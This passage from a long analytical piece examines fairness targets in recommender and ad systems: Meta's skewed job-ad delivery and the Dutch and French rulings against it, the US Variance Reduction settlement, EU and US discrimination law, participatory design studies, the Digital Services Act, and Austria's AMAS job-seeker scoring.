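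The group ran the test in the Netherlands, France, Britain, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. The split was wider in the Netherlands for some jobs. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* reports that 96% of viewers of the mechanic advertisement there were men and 97% of viewers of the receptionist advertisement were women.

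This is good evidence that the algorithm can produce a heavily skewed audience when the advertiser has not asked for one, but it doesn't explain the skew. Men may click on such advertisements more often, other advertisers may be paying more to reach women, or more men may be qualified mechanics. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes a 2021 audit in the United States that addressed the last possibility by controlling for qualifications. The auditors compared advertisements for similar jobs at companies that employ different proportions of men and women, such as delivery drivers for Domino's, who are mostly men, and for Instacart, where more of the drivers are women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to an audience with a larger share of men, although both jobs required much the same skills.

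### Two rulings without a number

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Institute that had advised Breeze. In an opinion of 18 February 2025, the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary was indirectly discriminating by gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equal treatment law and that the test results were enough to create a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to refute that presumption and failed to do so. The Institute said Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to take "neutralizing measures".

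The French Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after Global Witness and two French women's organisations complained. It found that Meta's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and gave Meta three months to put measures in place. In November, Meta rejected the decision and said it was assessing its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

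The Defender also classed this as indirect discrimination, although treating people differently because of their gender sounds more like direct discrimination. Lütz (2026) points out in *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* that the classification determines whether a company can try to justify what it did. Meta could defend indirect discrimination by showing that its system uses proportionate means to achieve a legitimate aim, but EU law allows very few defences of direct discrimination.

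Accounts of the two rulings describe duties to monitor and correct, but no required share of women in the audience, which leaves Meta to choose a baseline. Suppose that 5% of Dutch mechanics are women. If Meta uses the workforce as its baseline, an audience that is 4% women falls short by 20%. If it uses adult Facebook users, about half of whom are women, the same audience falls short by 92%. The Institute's concern about stereotyping suggests that copying the workforce would not be enough, because the stereotype comes from the workforce. But the lack of a stated share may mean that equal audiences aren't required either.

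Neither ruling can by itself force Meta to change anything. The French decision is a recommendation. Dotto reports for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the Dutch opinion is not legally binding, although a court would have to consider it if the case went further. The Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told CNN that the opinion could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to modify particular algorithms.

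### The American settlement and its numbers

Meta accepted a much more exact standard in June 2022, when it settled a lawsuit by the US Justice Department. The department alleged that Meta's delivery of housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which works during an advertising campaign:

1. The system identifies the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's chosen criteria.
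2. Once enough people have seen the advertisement, it measures the mix of people in the actual audience.
3. It compares the two mixes. If they differ too much, it changes how strongly the advertisement competes for the next places on users' screens.
4. It repeats the measurement and adjustment as the campaign continues.

Meta knows most users' stated gender. It estimates the racial mix of an audience from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy. The variance is the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two mixes to match:

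variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |actual share − eligible share|

If half of the eligible audience are women and women get 35% of the views, the variance is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15 percentage points.

In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that, by the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. The remaining advertisements could exceed the limit by any amount. If half the eligible audience were women, an advertisement met the limit for sex when women got between 40% and 60% of its views.

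The settlement covered only housing advertisements shown to users in the United States, as Global Witness complained. Meta has also changed how it delivers job and credit advertisements there, according to Dotto, but has not made the same changes worldwide. If Meta applied the 10% limit to the Dutch advertisement for mechanics, women's share of the audience would have to rise from 4% to about 40%.

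Court oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026. Once the agreement expires, it no longer obliges Meta to keep the system, so whether Meta keeps it depends on company policy and on what the law otherwise requires.

### What can go wrong when the numbers are right

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance with the goals. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova examined whether meeting the goals gives people better access to housing. They bought real advertisements and found that the system reduced variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people.

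Imana and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the settlement's terms. One is that the goals permit levelling down. Suppose an advertisement for a flat reaches 800 men and 200 women from an evenly split eligible audience. Meta could bring the variance to zero by reaching 500 of each, or by reaching 200 of each. The second option helps no woman and means that 600 fewer men see the advertisement. Another weakness is that the settlement's measure counts views instead of people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and 10 women each see it ten times, the two groups have equal views. Imana and colleagues also tested another way to reduce the variance, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

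Measuring sex and race separately can hide a further problem. Suppose half of the eligible audience are women, and a fifth of the women and a fifth of the men are Black. The right-hand column shows an audience that would pass both tests perfectly.

| Group | Share of eligible audience | Share of actual audience |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10% | 0% |
| Black men | 10% | 20% |
| Other women | 40% | 50% |
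| Other men | 40% | 30% |

Women still get half of the views and Black people a fifth, but no Black woman sees the advertisement.

Even a system without these faults would leave in place any injustice that had already shaped the eligible audience. If a landlord advertises to people living near a suburb that redlining once closed to Black families, few of the eligible users may be Black, and the system will aim for that small share. It also can't make the rent affordable or stop the landlord from turning an applicant away.

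For job advertisements, matching the eligible audience can be a more ambitious target than matching the qualified pool. Half of the adults on Facebook are women, but few of them have trained as mechanics. MIT Technology Review reported that American employment law accepts a skewed audience if legitimate differences in qualifications explain it, and that housing law is stricter. An evenly split audience for mechanics' jobs may therefore go beyond what employment law requires. An even split is still a good target when the job offers training or needs no special qualification, because the advertisement may be how someone learns that the work is open to them. The case for it is weaker when an employer urgently needs an experienced mechanic and pays for every view.

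### When a correction becomes a preference

A company that does more than the law requires to help one group could discriminate against the other. EU law deals with this mainly through its rules on positive action. Under the EU's equality directives, member states may allow measures that "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to a protected attribute. The directives do not require member states to allow them, and some national laws do not extend this permission to private companies. A recruiting site's legal options therefore depend partly on where it operates.

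The Court of Justice of the European Union set the main limits in four cases about women's careers, which Weerts and colleagues review.

| Case | The employer's rule | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Where women were under-represented, an equally qualified woman automatically got the post | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same preference, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance towards him | Lawful |
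| *Badeck* (2000) | A minimum share of posts for women, at least equal to their share of graduates in the subject, with an individual assessment of every candidate | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman could get a post ahead of a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

An employer may use sex to decide between equally qualified candidates, but only if it also considers each person's circumstances. Lawyers call the exception for individual circumstances a saving clause.

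These rules are hard to translate into scores. Weerts and colleagues ask whether a woman with a score of 0.90 and a man with 0.92 are equally qualified. They suggest that a system might treat candidates as equal when their scores are within 0.05 of each other, and then prefer the under-represented group. In the example of six applicants for a software job, the scores ran from 0.80 down to 0.75, with the three men just ahead of the three women. A margin of 0.05 makes all six equal, so the rule could move every woman above every man and swap the two groups' exposure. Weerts and colleagues think that a fully automatic preference would probably be unlawful in any case, because nobody would have considered the candidates individually.

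A human reviewer does not fully solve this. In the *Schufa* case, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if it plays an important part in the lender's final choice. A recruiter who contacts only the top ten names may be relying on the ranking in a similar way.

The Court has been more relaxed about measures that come before the hiring decision. It generally accepts training programmes and outreach, such as advertising aimed at women. In *Badeck* it also accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women where women were under-represented. This should matter a lot for recommenders, because most of them propose people or opportunities and leave the decision to someone else. Meta could probably defend a more balanced audience for job advertisements as outreach. The recruiting site's 30% target is closer to the interview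 rule, since everyone on the list is qualified and recruiters remain free to choose. The comparison is imperfect because an employer can add an interview without cancelling anyone else's, while moving one candidate to the top of a list always moves another down.

### Is it positive action at all?

Many corrections may not need to pass these tests. Weerts and colleagues argue that a measure that stops a system from discriminating is part of the ordinary duty not to discriminate. Calling such a measure a preference assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral. If recruiters clicked on women's profiles less often because of prejudice, a site that corrects for this is removing an unfair advantage for men.

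Their argument doesn't cover every correction. They say that correcting an inaccurate label amounts to treating equals equally, but that correcting for real inequalities in people's lives, which a label may record accurately, goes further and may count as positive action. They also warn that demographic parity is a crude way to correct an inaccurate label, because it assumes that mismeasurement explains the whole difference between groups. On the recruiting site, a 30% target would count as preventing discrimination if recruiters had passed over qualified women. A 50% target would also compensate for unequal access to engineering courses, so it would be much harder to describe as preventing discrimination by the site.

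Whether a system is lawful can depend on its method as well as its target. If a model makes more errors about women because its training data includes too few of them, giving women's records more weight in training may improve its accuracy for women without making it worse for men. Weerts and colleagues see no real preference for women in that. But adding a fixed bonus to every woman's score is much more likely to be unlawful, even if it makes the scores more accurate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled against using sex as a stand-in for things like driving behaviour when setting insurance premiums. The insurer in the red-car example, which uses drivers' ethnicity to avoid overcharging one group, could face the same objection.

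Other legal scholars describe fairness corrections as "algorithmic positive action" because of how the corrections affect individuals. When base rates differ and the model is imperfect, demographic parity and equalised odds can both require a system to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. To someone who loses a place as a result, this looks like a quota. If courts accepted every such correction as a way of preventing discrimination, companies could also avoid the limits on positive action in *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson* by building the preference into their software.

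This objection is strong if the scores measure what matters well, but weaker if they don't, because two people with the same score may then not be equally qualified. The dispute therefore depends largely on evidence about the label, and a site that wants to describe its correction as prevention should have that evidence before it changes the list. Name-swapping experiments or anonymously marked tests would provide better evidence than the click log.

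Proving a wider injustice would not necessarily create a duty to correct it. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court held that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept many women from qualifying. Weerts and colleagues add that differences in education can justify a selection procedure, even when past discrimination helped cause those differences. So EU law probably does not require the recruiting site to close the gap between 50% and 30%. Weerts and colleagues would like a stronger duty, requiring organisations to justify their choice of label and show what they had done to prevent discrimination.

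Lawmakers have set numerical targets for company boards, but not for recommendations. A 2022 EU directive requires large listed companies to aim for the under-represented sex to hold at least 40% of non-executive director positions, or 33% of all director positions.

### American law after 2023

American law prohibits two kinds of discrimination, and avoiding one can make it harder for a company to avoid the other. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

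A disparate-impact case about hiring has three stages. The workers show that a particular practice puts their group at a disadvantage. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the workers can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

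Federal guidelines from 1978 gave a rough test for the first stage, in which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate was generally a warning sign. The recruiting site distributes exposure instead of jobs, so the test applies only by analogy. A qualified woman there gets 41% as much exposure as a qualified man. That ratio would reach four-fifths if women got about 26% of total exposure. The guideline was a trigger for closer examination, so 26% is not a target that the law endorses.

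A company that responds to a disparity by adjusting results can break the rule against disparate treatment. The 1991 law forbids employers to change scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case if it used the results. Courts have not settled how far these rules apply to a website that re-ranks candidates for other companies, but the rules make it legally risky to adjust rankings by race or sex.

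The Supreme Court increased the risk in 2023 when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The case concerned universities, and older decisions that allow employers some voluntary affirmative action remain in place. But Weerts and colleagues note that the ruling contains broad statements of principle that may affect affirmative action elsewhere. They describe two views of equality behind this debate: that the government may not classify people by race, and that it should reform institutions that keep historically oppressed groups in a lower position.

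Federal enforcement has since moved sharply towards the first view. An executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, required agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing ones. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act. Some states also have their own rules, such as a 2024 Illinois law against employers using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

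Private claims may therefore matter more than they used to. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge let part of the case proceed, ruling that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used the software. The group Real Women in Trucking also complained to the federal employment agency about Facebook's job advertisements, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

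In 2022 the Justice Department agreed to the Variance Reduction System, which steers advertisements according to the estimated race of their audience. The department seems very unlikely to propose such a remedy under the 2025 order.

For an American company, the safest correction is probably one that improves the label and leaves protected attributes out of the final scores. For example, the hospital algorithm switched from predicting costs alone to predicting costs and illness. Researchers needed data on race to find the problem, but the new label applied to every patient in the same way. Improving the label can't close a gap that remains when the label is sound.

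### Using sensitive data to find the bias

A company has to know who belongs to which group before it can measure a disparity, and EU law restricts some of this data more than the rest. The GDPR's restrictions on ethnicity data, which made it hard for Breeze to check its app, also cover religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. Meta and the recruiting site can therefore check for gender gaps under the ordinary data protection rules, but they need a specific exception to check for ethnic gaps.

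Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally provided such an exception for developers of high-risk systems. They could use such data only if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and they had to limit access to it, protect people's identities, keep it from other organisations and delete it after use. Article 4a, which became law in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the permission beyond high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas. Lütz, who discussed Article 4a in April 2026 when it was still a proposal, observes a tension between collecting such data to prevent discrimination and protecting people's privacy.

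The duty to look for bias is separate from permission to collect the data. The Act classes systems that place targeted job advertisements or filter applicants as high-risk, so their developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. Lütz reports that, in the version the European Parliament adopted in March 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. The proposed reform also reduced the powers of the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which could make outside checks harder as companies gain more freedom to run their own checks.

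Permission to collect data under these provisions does not make the correction based on that data lawful. A recruiting site might use Article 4a to discover that it shows engineers from an ethnic minority half as often as other equally qualified engineers. If it added a fixed bonus to every minority candidate's score, a court could treat this as unlawful preference. The site would have a much stronger defence if it found that its model undervalued foreign degrees and corrected that for everyone who held one.

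## Who should set the target on a private platform?

Discrimination law rules out some targets but usually leaves a private platform with several to choose from. On most platforms, the company's engineers, designers and managers make that choice. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. The team spots an opportunity for new recommendations, tries out designs on old data and perhaps shows them to a few users. It then runs a live test and judges the new version by clicks, time spent or purchases. Users take part mainly by supplying data on their behaviour. On the recruiting site, the engineers being listed have no say in whether recruiters' clicks are the right measure of a good list.

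Companies have many goals to choose from. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) takes independent advice as its benchmark and lists fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform away from it. Some are directly commercial, some strategic, and some concern influence or users' welfare.

### Four claims to decide

The owners of the recruiting site paid for it, bear its losses and employ the people who understand it. They can also claim editorial freedom, because choosing and ordering material can express a view, as in a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court said that platforms engage in protected expression when they select and order other people's posts by their own standards. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. An owner who says that the algorithm only follows users' clicks therefore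 has a weaker claim to editorial freedom.

The owners' expertise is mostly in how to reach a target, not in which target to choose. The site's engineers know how to give women 30% of the exposure, but they are no better placed than anyone else to say whether 30% is fair. Unhappy members can leave, but if most recruiters use the site, they could miss out on a job by doing so.

Users have a claim because recommendations take up their time and affect what they learn. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (Sonboli, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 30 students at an American university. Very few had thought about fairness to providers, though many thought it important after discussing it. Several wanted to choose between fair and personalised recommendations, and one called the fair kind "manipulative in some sort of way". Letting users choose addresses that worry, but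 it is a poor way to decide what happens to other people. If each recruiter could switch off the 30% target, those who overlook women would probably be the most likely to do so.

The people a recommender ranks bear many of its effects, whether or not they are its customers, and they may notice harms that its designers miss. However, each of them stands to gain from more exposure, which is limited. It is also hard to say who counts as affected. A woman whose school steered her away from engineering has a stake in how the profession treats women, but she will never appear on the site.

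Elected lawmakers answer to people who aren't members of a site as well as to those who are. They can also bind every competitor, which matters if a site that gives up some clicks for fairness would lose customers to one that doesn't. The main danger is that a government with power over rankings could use it to promote itself or hide its critics. This is a serious objection to official targets for news, but a much weaker one for job advertisements, where states already forbid discrimination.

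These claims conflict less if the parties decide different things. Lawmakers can set limits, users can decide what mainly affects them, and owners can choose the technical method. That leaves the choice between lawful targets that move attention from some people to others. The people who gain or lose attention should have a real say in that choice, because they have the most at stake and the owners' expertise isn't enough to settle it.

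### Designing with the people affected

Participatory design is an attempt to give them that share. It began in Scandinavia, where trade unions wanted workers to influence the technology they used. Ekstrand and colleagues apply it to recommenders with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that aims at social good depends on someone's judgement of what is good.
2. If designers make that judgement alone, they may impose values that the people affected do not share.
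3. Asking those people for their opinions is not enough if the designers still decide what to do with the answers.
4. So the people affected should share control over the goal, the design and the test of success.

Ekstrand and colleagues describe four levels of participation. In consultation, designers ask people for their opinions, for example by surveying engineers. Involvement gives people more substantial chances to contribute. At the third level, also called participation, they guide the design and may set the agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over goals and outcomes, so the recruiting site could not launch a new ranking until the engineers' representatives agreed that the tests showed it was good enough.

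Ekstrand and colleagues discuss schoolteachers looking for factual texts, such as newspaper articles, for young pupils. In interviews, teachers said they often could not find what they wanted on Google and that search engines led them to articles behind paywalls. They wanted free texts that matched the curriculum and their pupils' interests, with a filter for reading level. The paywall problem could easily go unnoticed in click data, since a teacher who opens an article and meets a paywall has still clicked. Ekstrand and colleagues want teachers to help set the model's objective and measures of success, as well as the page layout. They complain that much educational software serves administrators and technologists instead of pupils.

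This is a relatively easy case, because teachers are experts, use the tool themselves and want much the same thing from it. Engineers on the recruiting site, by contrast, compete with each other for places. The teachers were also only consulted, through interviews, so the case is better evidence that designers miss things than that shared control works. Ekstrand and colleagues accept that participants will have conflicting goals, and suggest that they agree on which goals come first. They expect the approach to start with small systems, because a group small enough to manage can hardly represent users all over the world. They also acknowledge that sharing power can conflict with a company's need for profit.

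### What Kiva's staff wanted to measure

The conflict with profit should be milder at Kiva, an American nonprofit. Its website lets people lend money, most often $25 at a time, to borrowers in poorer communities, and its recommender influences which borrowers they see. For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. In the first, staff worked out what fair search results would be for a new lender, and in the second, they did the same for personalised emails to existing lenders. In each session, they chose the three most important factors and discussed how these would affect everyone involved.

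Each workshop had to name three indicators of fairness. The most popular were lender conversion, which the study describes as the number of lenders who keep coming back, and the funding rate of loans that were nearly funded or about to expire. Staff also wanted to know how borrowers' photographs affected their chances, since a clear picture of a smiling face might attract more money. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues suggest tracking how many lenders search for loans on their own and how many rely on recommendations. They plan to put such figures on a dashboard for staff to discuss.

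The staff disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One compared the site to a farmers' market where stallholders take turns in the best places, and suggested rotating loans in the same way. Another worried about "playing God" and asked whether lenders should instead get good filters and decide for themselves what was fair. Some feared that personalised lists would trap lenders in an "echo chamber", but showing people the kinds of loan they already like might keep them lending, which would fund more borrowers. One employee was not sure that equal funding speed was a measure of fairness.

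No borrower or lender took part, so the staff spoke for them. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues explain that privacy rules kept them from contacting lenders, and that distance, language and ethical concerns made it hard to include borrowers. This may well have affected the choice of indicators. One employee argued that returning lenders help borrowers by bringing in more money later. That is plausible for borrowers as a whole, but a borrower whose loan expires unfunded this month gains nothing from that later money and might have chosen a different indicator.

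### Measures designed by creators and dating-app users

In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked providers to each design a measure of fairness. They held 90-minute online focus groups with six people who post art, videos and other content, and seven who use dating apps. One creator proposed that average exposure should differ by no more than 5% between demographic groups. A dating-app user suggested that an app is fair if it shows a user's profile to at least 50–60% of the people that user wants to reach.

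The creators mostly complained of too little exposure, while the dating-app users often complained of exposure to the wrong people. One woman wanted to meet women, but men kept seeing and liking her profile. Another user received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. This is a problem for the equal-exposure target in the Breeze case, which counts every view as a benefit. A dating app could show minority users' profiles as often as everyone else's, and those users could still receive more abuse.

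Participants' demands also conflicted. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art, while another member of the same group made such art and thought a ban would be unfair. Some dating-app users wanted more varied suggestions but worried that these would expose people, such as transgender users, to hostility. One participant pointed out that a platform could meet its fairness threshold by being so unpleasant for a group that few of its members stayed.

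Smith and colleagues found participants through social media and personal networks. Nine of the 13 were women. Twelve described themselves as white, some also as Hispanic, Latine or Jewish, and none as Black. The groups could still reveal problems that designers had missed, but their makeup made them a poor basis for choosing an ethnic target for a dating app. Smith and colleagues also warn that participants' wishes can clash with fairness to others. Some participants thought it unfair for an app to ignore their stated preferences, even though following those preferences may reproduce discrimination.

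### Who gets a say, and how much?

A random sample of members would be more representative than volunteers, but it would still leave out people who had given up on the site. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues warn that participation can also increase inequality if the most vocal or available people dominate.

Even a better sample of participants would know less than the company. Most of the people Smith and colleagues spoke to were unsure how the algorithms worked, so some found it hard to say whether they were being treated fairly. The company holds the data and can steer a discussion by choosing which options to present. On the recruiting site, participants would need at least each group's exposure figures, and preferably an adviser from outside the company.

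Majority voting can also protect the status quo. Suppose the site lets its qualified engineers vote on whether to raise women's share of exposure from 15% to 30%, which would cut men's share from 85% to 70%. If 70 of every 100 voters are men and everyone votes for their own exposure, the proposal loses by 70 votes to 30. Giving women and men equal numbers of seats would produce a tie, and adding recruiters would let the recruiters decide. Women's chances shouldn't depend on how many men vote for the change, though some surely would. The site could instead make women's 30% share of the qualified pool the default target and require good evidence to depart from it.

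Participants may also disagree about what fairness covers. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), a study of how people review and negotiate fairness measures, some participants rejected a measure because it covered only qualified people, while others saw no point in considering unqualified people. This is close to the disagreement over whether the recruiting site's target should be 50% or 30%, and more discussion may not resolve it.

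Finally, a company can listen to everyone and then do what it had already planned. Critics call this "participation-washing". Neither study gave its participants a binding vote on a ranking. A good test of any such scheme is whether participants could stop a launch. A company that won't give them that power could at least publish their proposals and explain why it rejected any of them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

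Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all online platforms except those run by the smallest companies to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders, why these matter, and how users can change them. The Act's other main duties apply only to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Breeze is far below that threshold. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including risks to mental health and to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks.

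None of these articles sets a target distribution. The recruiting site could satisfy Article 27 by saying that it ranks people by skills, recent activity and the chance of a click, without mentioning that women get 15% of the exposure. A feed that doesn't use profiling isn't neutral either, since showing the newest posts first favours people who post often.

The duty to assess risks bears most directly on the choice of a target, because a very large job platform would have to consider whether its ranking discriminates. But the platform makes the first assessment itself. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's assessment in its 2025 report. TikTok tries not to show a series of similar videos that are acceptable individually but may do harm when repeated, such as videos about sadness. It does not state in the report how much repetition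 is too much. It rates the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Isola points out that the number of removals doesn't show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act by failing to properly assess and reduce this "rabbit hole" effect (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). The Commission had already made preliminary findings about TikTok's addictive design in February and its protection of minors in July. In July it also found that addictive features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations, broke the Act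 (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026).

In December, the Commission made another preliminary finding against Meta, this time over scam advertisements. A company can examine the file and reply before any final decision (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, mentions reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. At that revenue, its maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

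The threat is therefore substantial, but these cases concern harm to users, not how a platform divides exposure among providers. Even for users' well-being, Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that real reform needs binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. The EU's Digital Markets Act also limits how the largest platforms may rank things, but Franck and Peitz conclude that it does not regulate recommendation power as such. Within the limits of discrimination law, a platform can still choose its label, its target distribution, how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and whether to consult anyone.

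### Do people use the controls they get?

Some platforms now let users adjust their feeds. TikTok's Manage Topics has sliders for seeing more or less of a subject, and Instagram's Your Algorithm, launched in December 2025, shows users the topics behind their recommended videos and lets them change the list. Bluesky goes further by letting people choose feeds that other users built.

There is less evidence that such controls have much effect. Stray and colleagues listed "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems in 2022. They cite research in which fake controls made users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice large effects from real ones, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge a control. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) compared what YouTube recommended to people with and without working controls. The "Not interested"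 button prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Newer tools may work better. But Isola notes that TikTok still measures its tools by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether they reduce harmful repetition.

Even a control that works well changes only what its user sees. An engineer on the recruiting site could adjust her own feed as much as she liked and still not appear in more recruiters' searches. She would benefit more from seeing how often her profile appears compared with those of equally qualified members. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely studied this kind of transparency for providers.

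## Who should set the target when a public body uses the algorithm?

An engineer who dislikes the recruiting site can at least look for work elsewhere, but an unemployed Austrian who needs benefits can't take her claim to a competing employment office. The law also limits what public bodies may do, and they owe people equal treatment and reasons for their decisions. A forecast fits badly with the duty to give reasons because it concerns other people's results. Even if it is true that "people like you rarely find work," that is a weak reason to refuse someone a training course.

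Mistakes can also do more damage. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Xenidis, in *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, adds that the parents struggled to find out why the system had classed them as fraudsters, and struggled even more to challenge that classification.

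### Austria's three tiers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to introduce a system called AMAS nationwide at the start of 2021. A model would estimate each job seeker's chances from the past results of similar people and sort everyone into a high, medium or low tier. VOL.AT reported that the AMS wanted to use the tiers to distribute its support more efficiently. The middle tier was to get the additional help.

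The AMS's defence that the scores only described the job market has some merit. If employers hire women, older people and disabled people less often, a forecast that left this out would misidentify who needs help.

The problem is that under the AMS's plan for low scores, someone could get less help because employers had treated her unfairly. If she then stayed unemployed, her record would lead the next model to predict poor chances for people like her. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) also see significant risks to data protection, transparency and fair procedure in the AMS's use of the system.

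### The same score can bring more help or less

Suppose a man has a 27% chance of finding six months' work within two years, and a woman with the same record has a 24% chance because of prejudice among employers. The AMS's lower cut-off was 25%, so he would be in the middle tier and she in the bottom one. Under the Austrian policy, she would lose the additional help because of this gap of three percentage points. In Sweden, where the employment service gives more support to people with worse prospects, the same gap would give her higher priority.

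Even the Austrian policy would favour women near the upper cut-off. If a man had a 68% chance of finding three months' work within seven months and a similar woman had a 64% chance, she would get the additional help given to the middle tier, while he would be in the top tier and get less.

A forecast of who will find work doesn't show how much a course would improve anyone's chances. So the AMS couldn't rely on the forecast alone if it replied that it should spend its limited money where it does most good. The table gives invented figures for three groups under two assumptions about the effect of a course.

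| Group | Chance of work without a course | With a course, if it helps the middle group most | With a course, if it helps the bottom group most |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Middle | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Low | 20% | 25% | 35% |

If the aim is to get as many people as possible into work, the middle group gets the courses under the first assumption, because 100 courses there lead to 15 more jobs. Under the second assumption, the bottom group gets them, because 100 courses lead to 15 more jobs there and 8 in the middle group. If the aim is to help the worst-off first, the bottom group gets the courses under both assumptions, though under the first this means 10 fewer jobs for every 100 courses than giving them to the middle group. The scores in the first column are the same in every case, so the target comes from the policy attached to the score. Defending that policy requires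 both evidence about the effects of courses and a view about who should come first.

### Five years in court

The Austrian dispute centred on data protection law. On 19 August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited the use of AMAS from January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. According to a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH, the authority reasoned that a public body needs a sufficiently specific law before it can process people's data in this way, and that the provisions the AMS relied on described its aims and tasks only in general terms. The authority also regarded the scoring as profiling.

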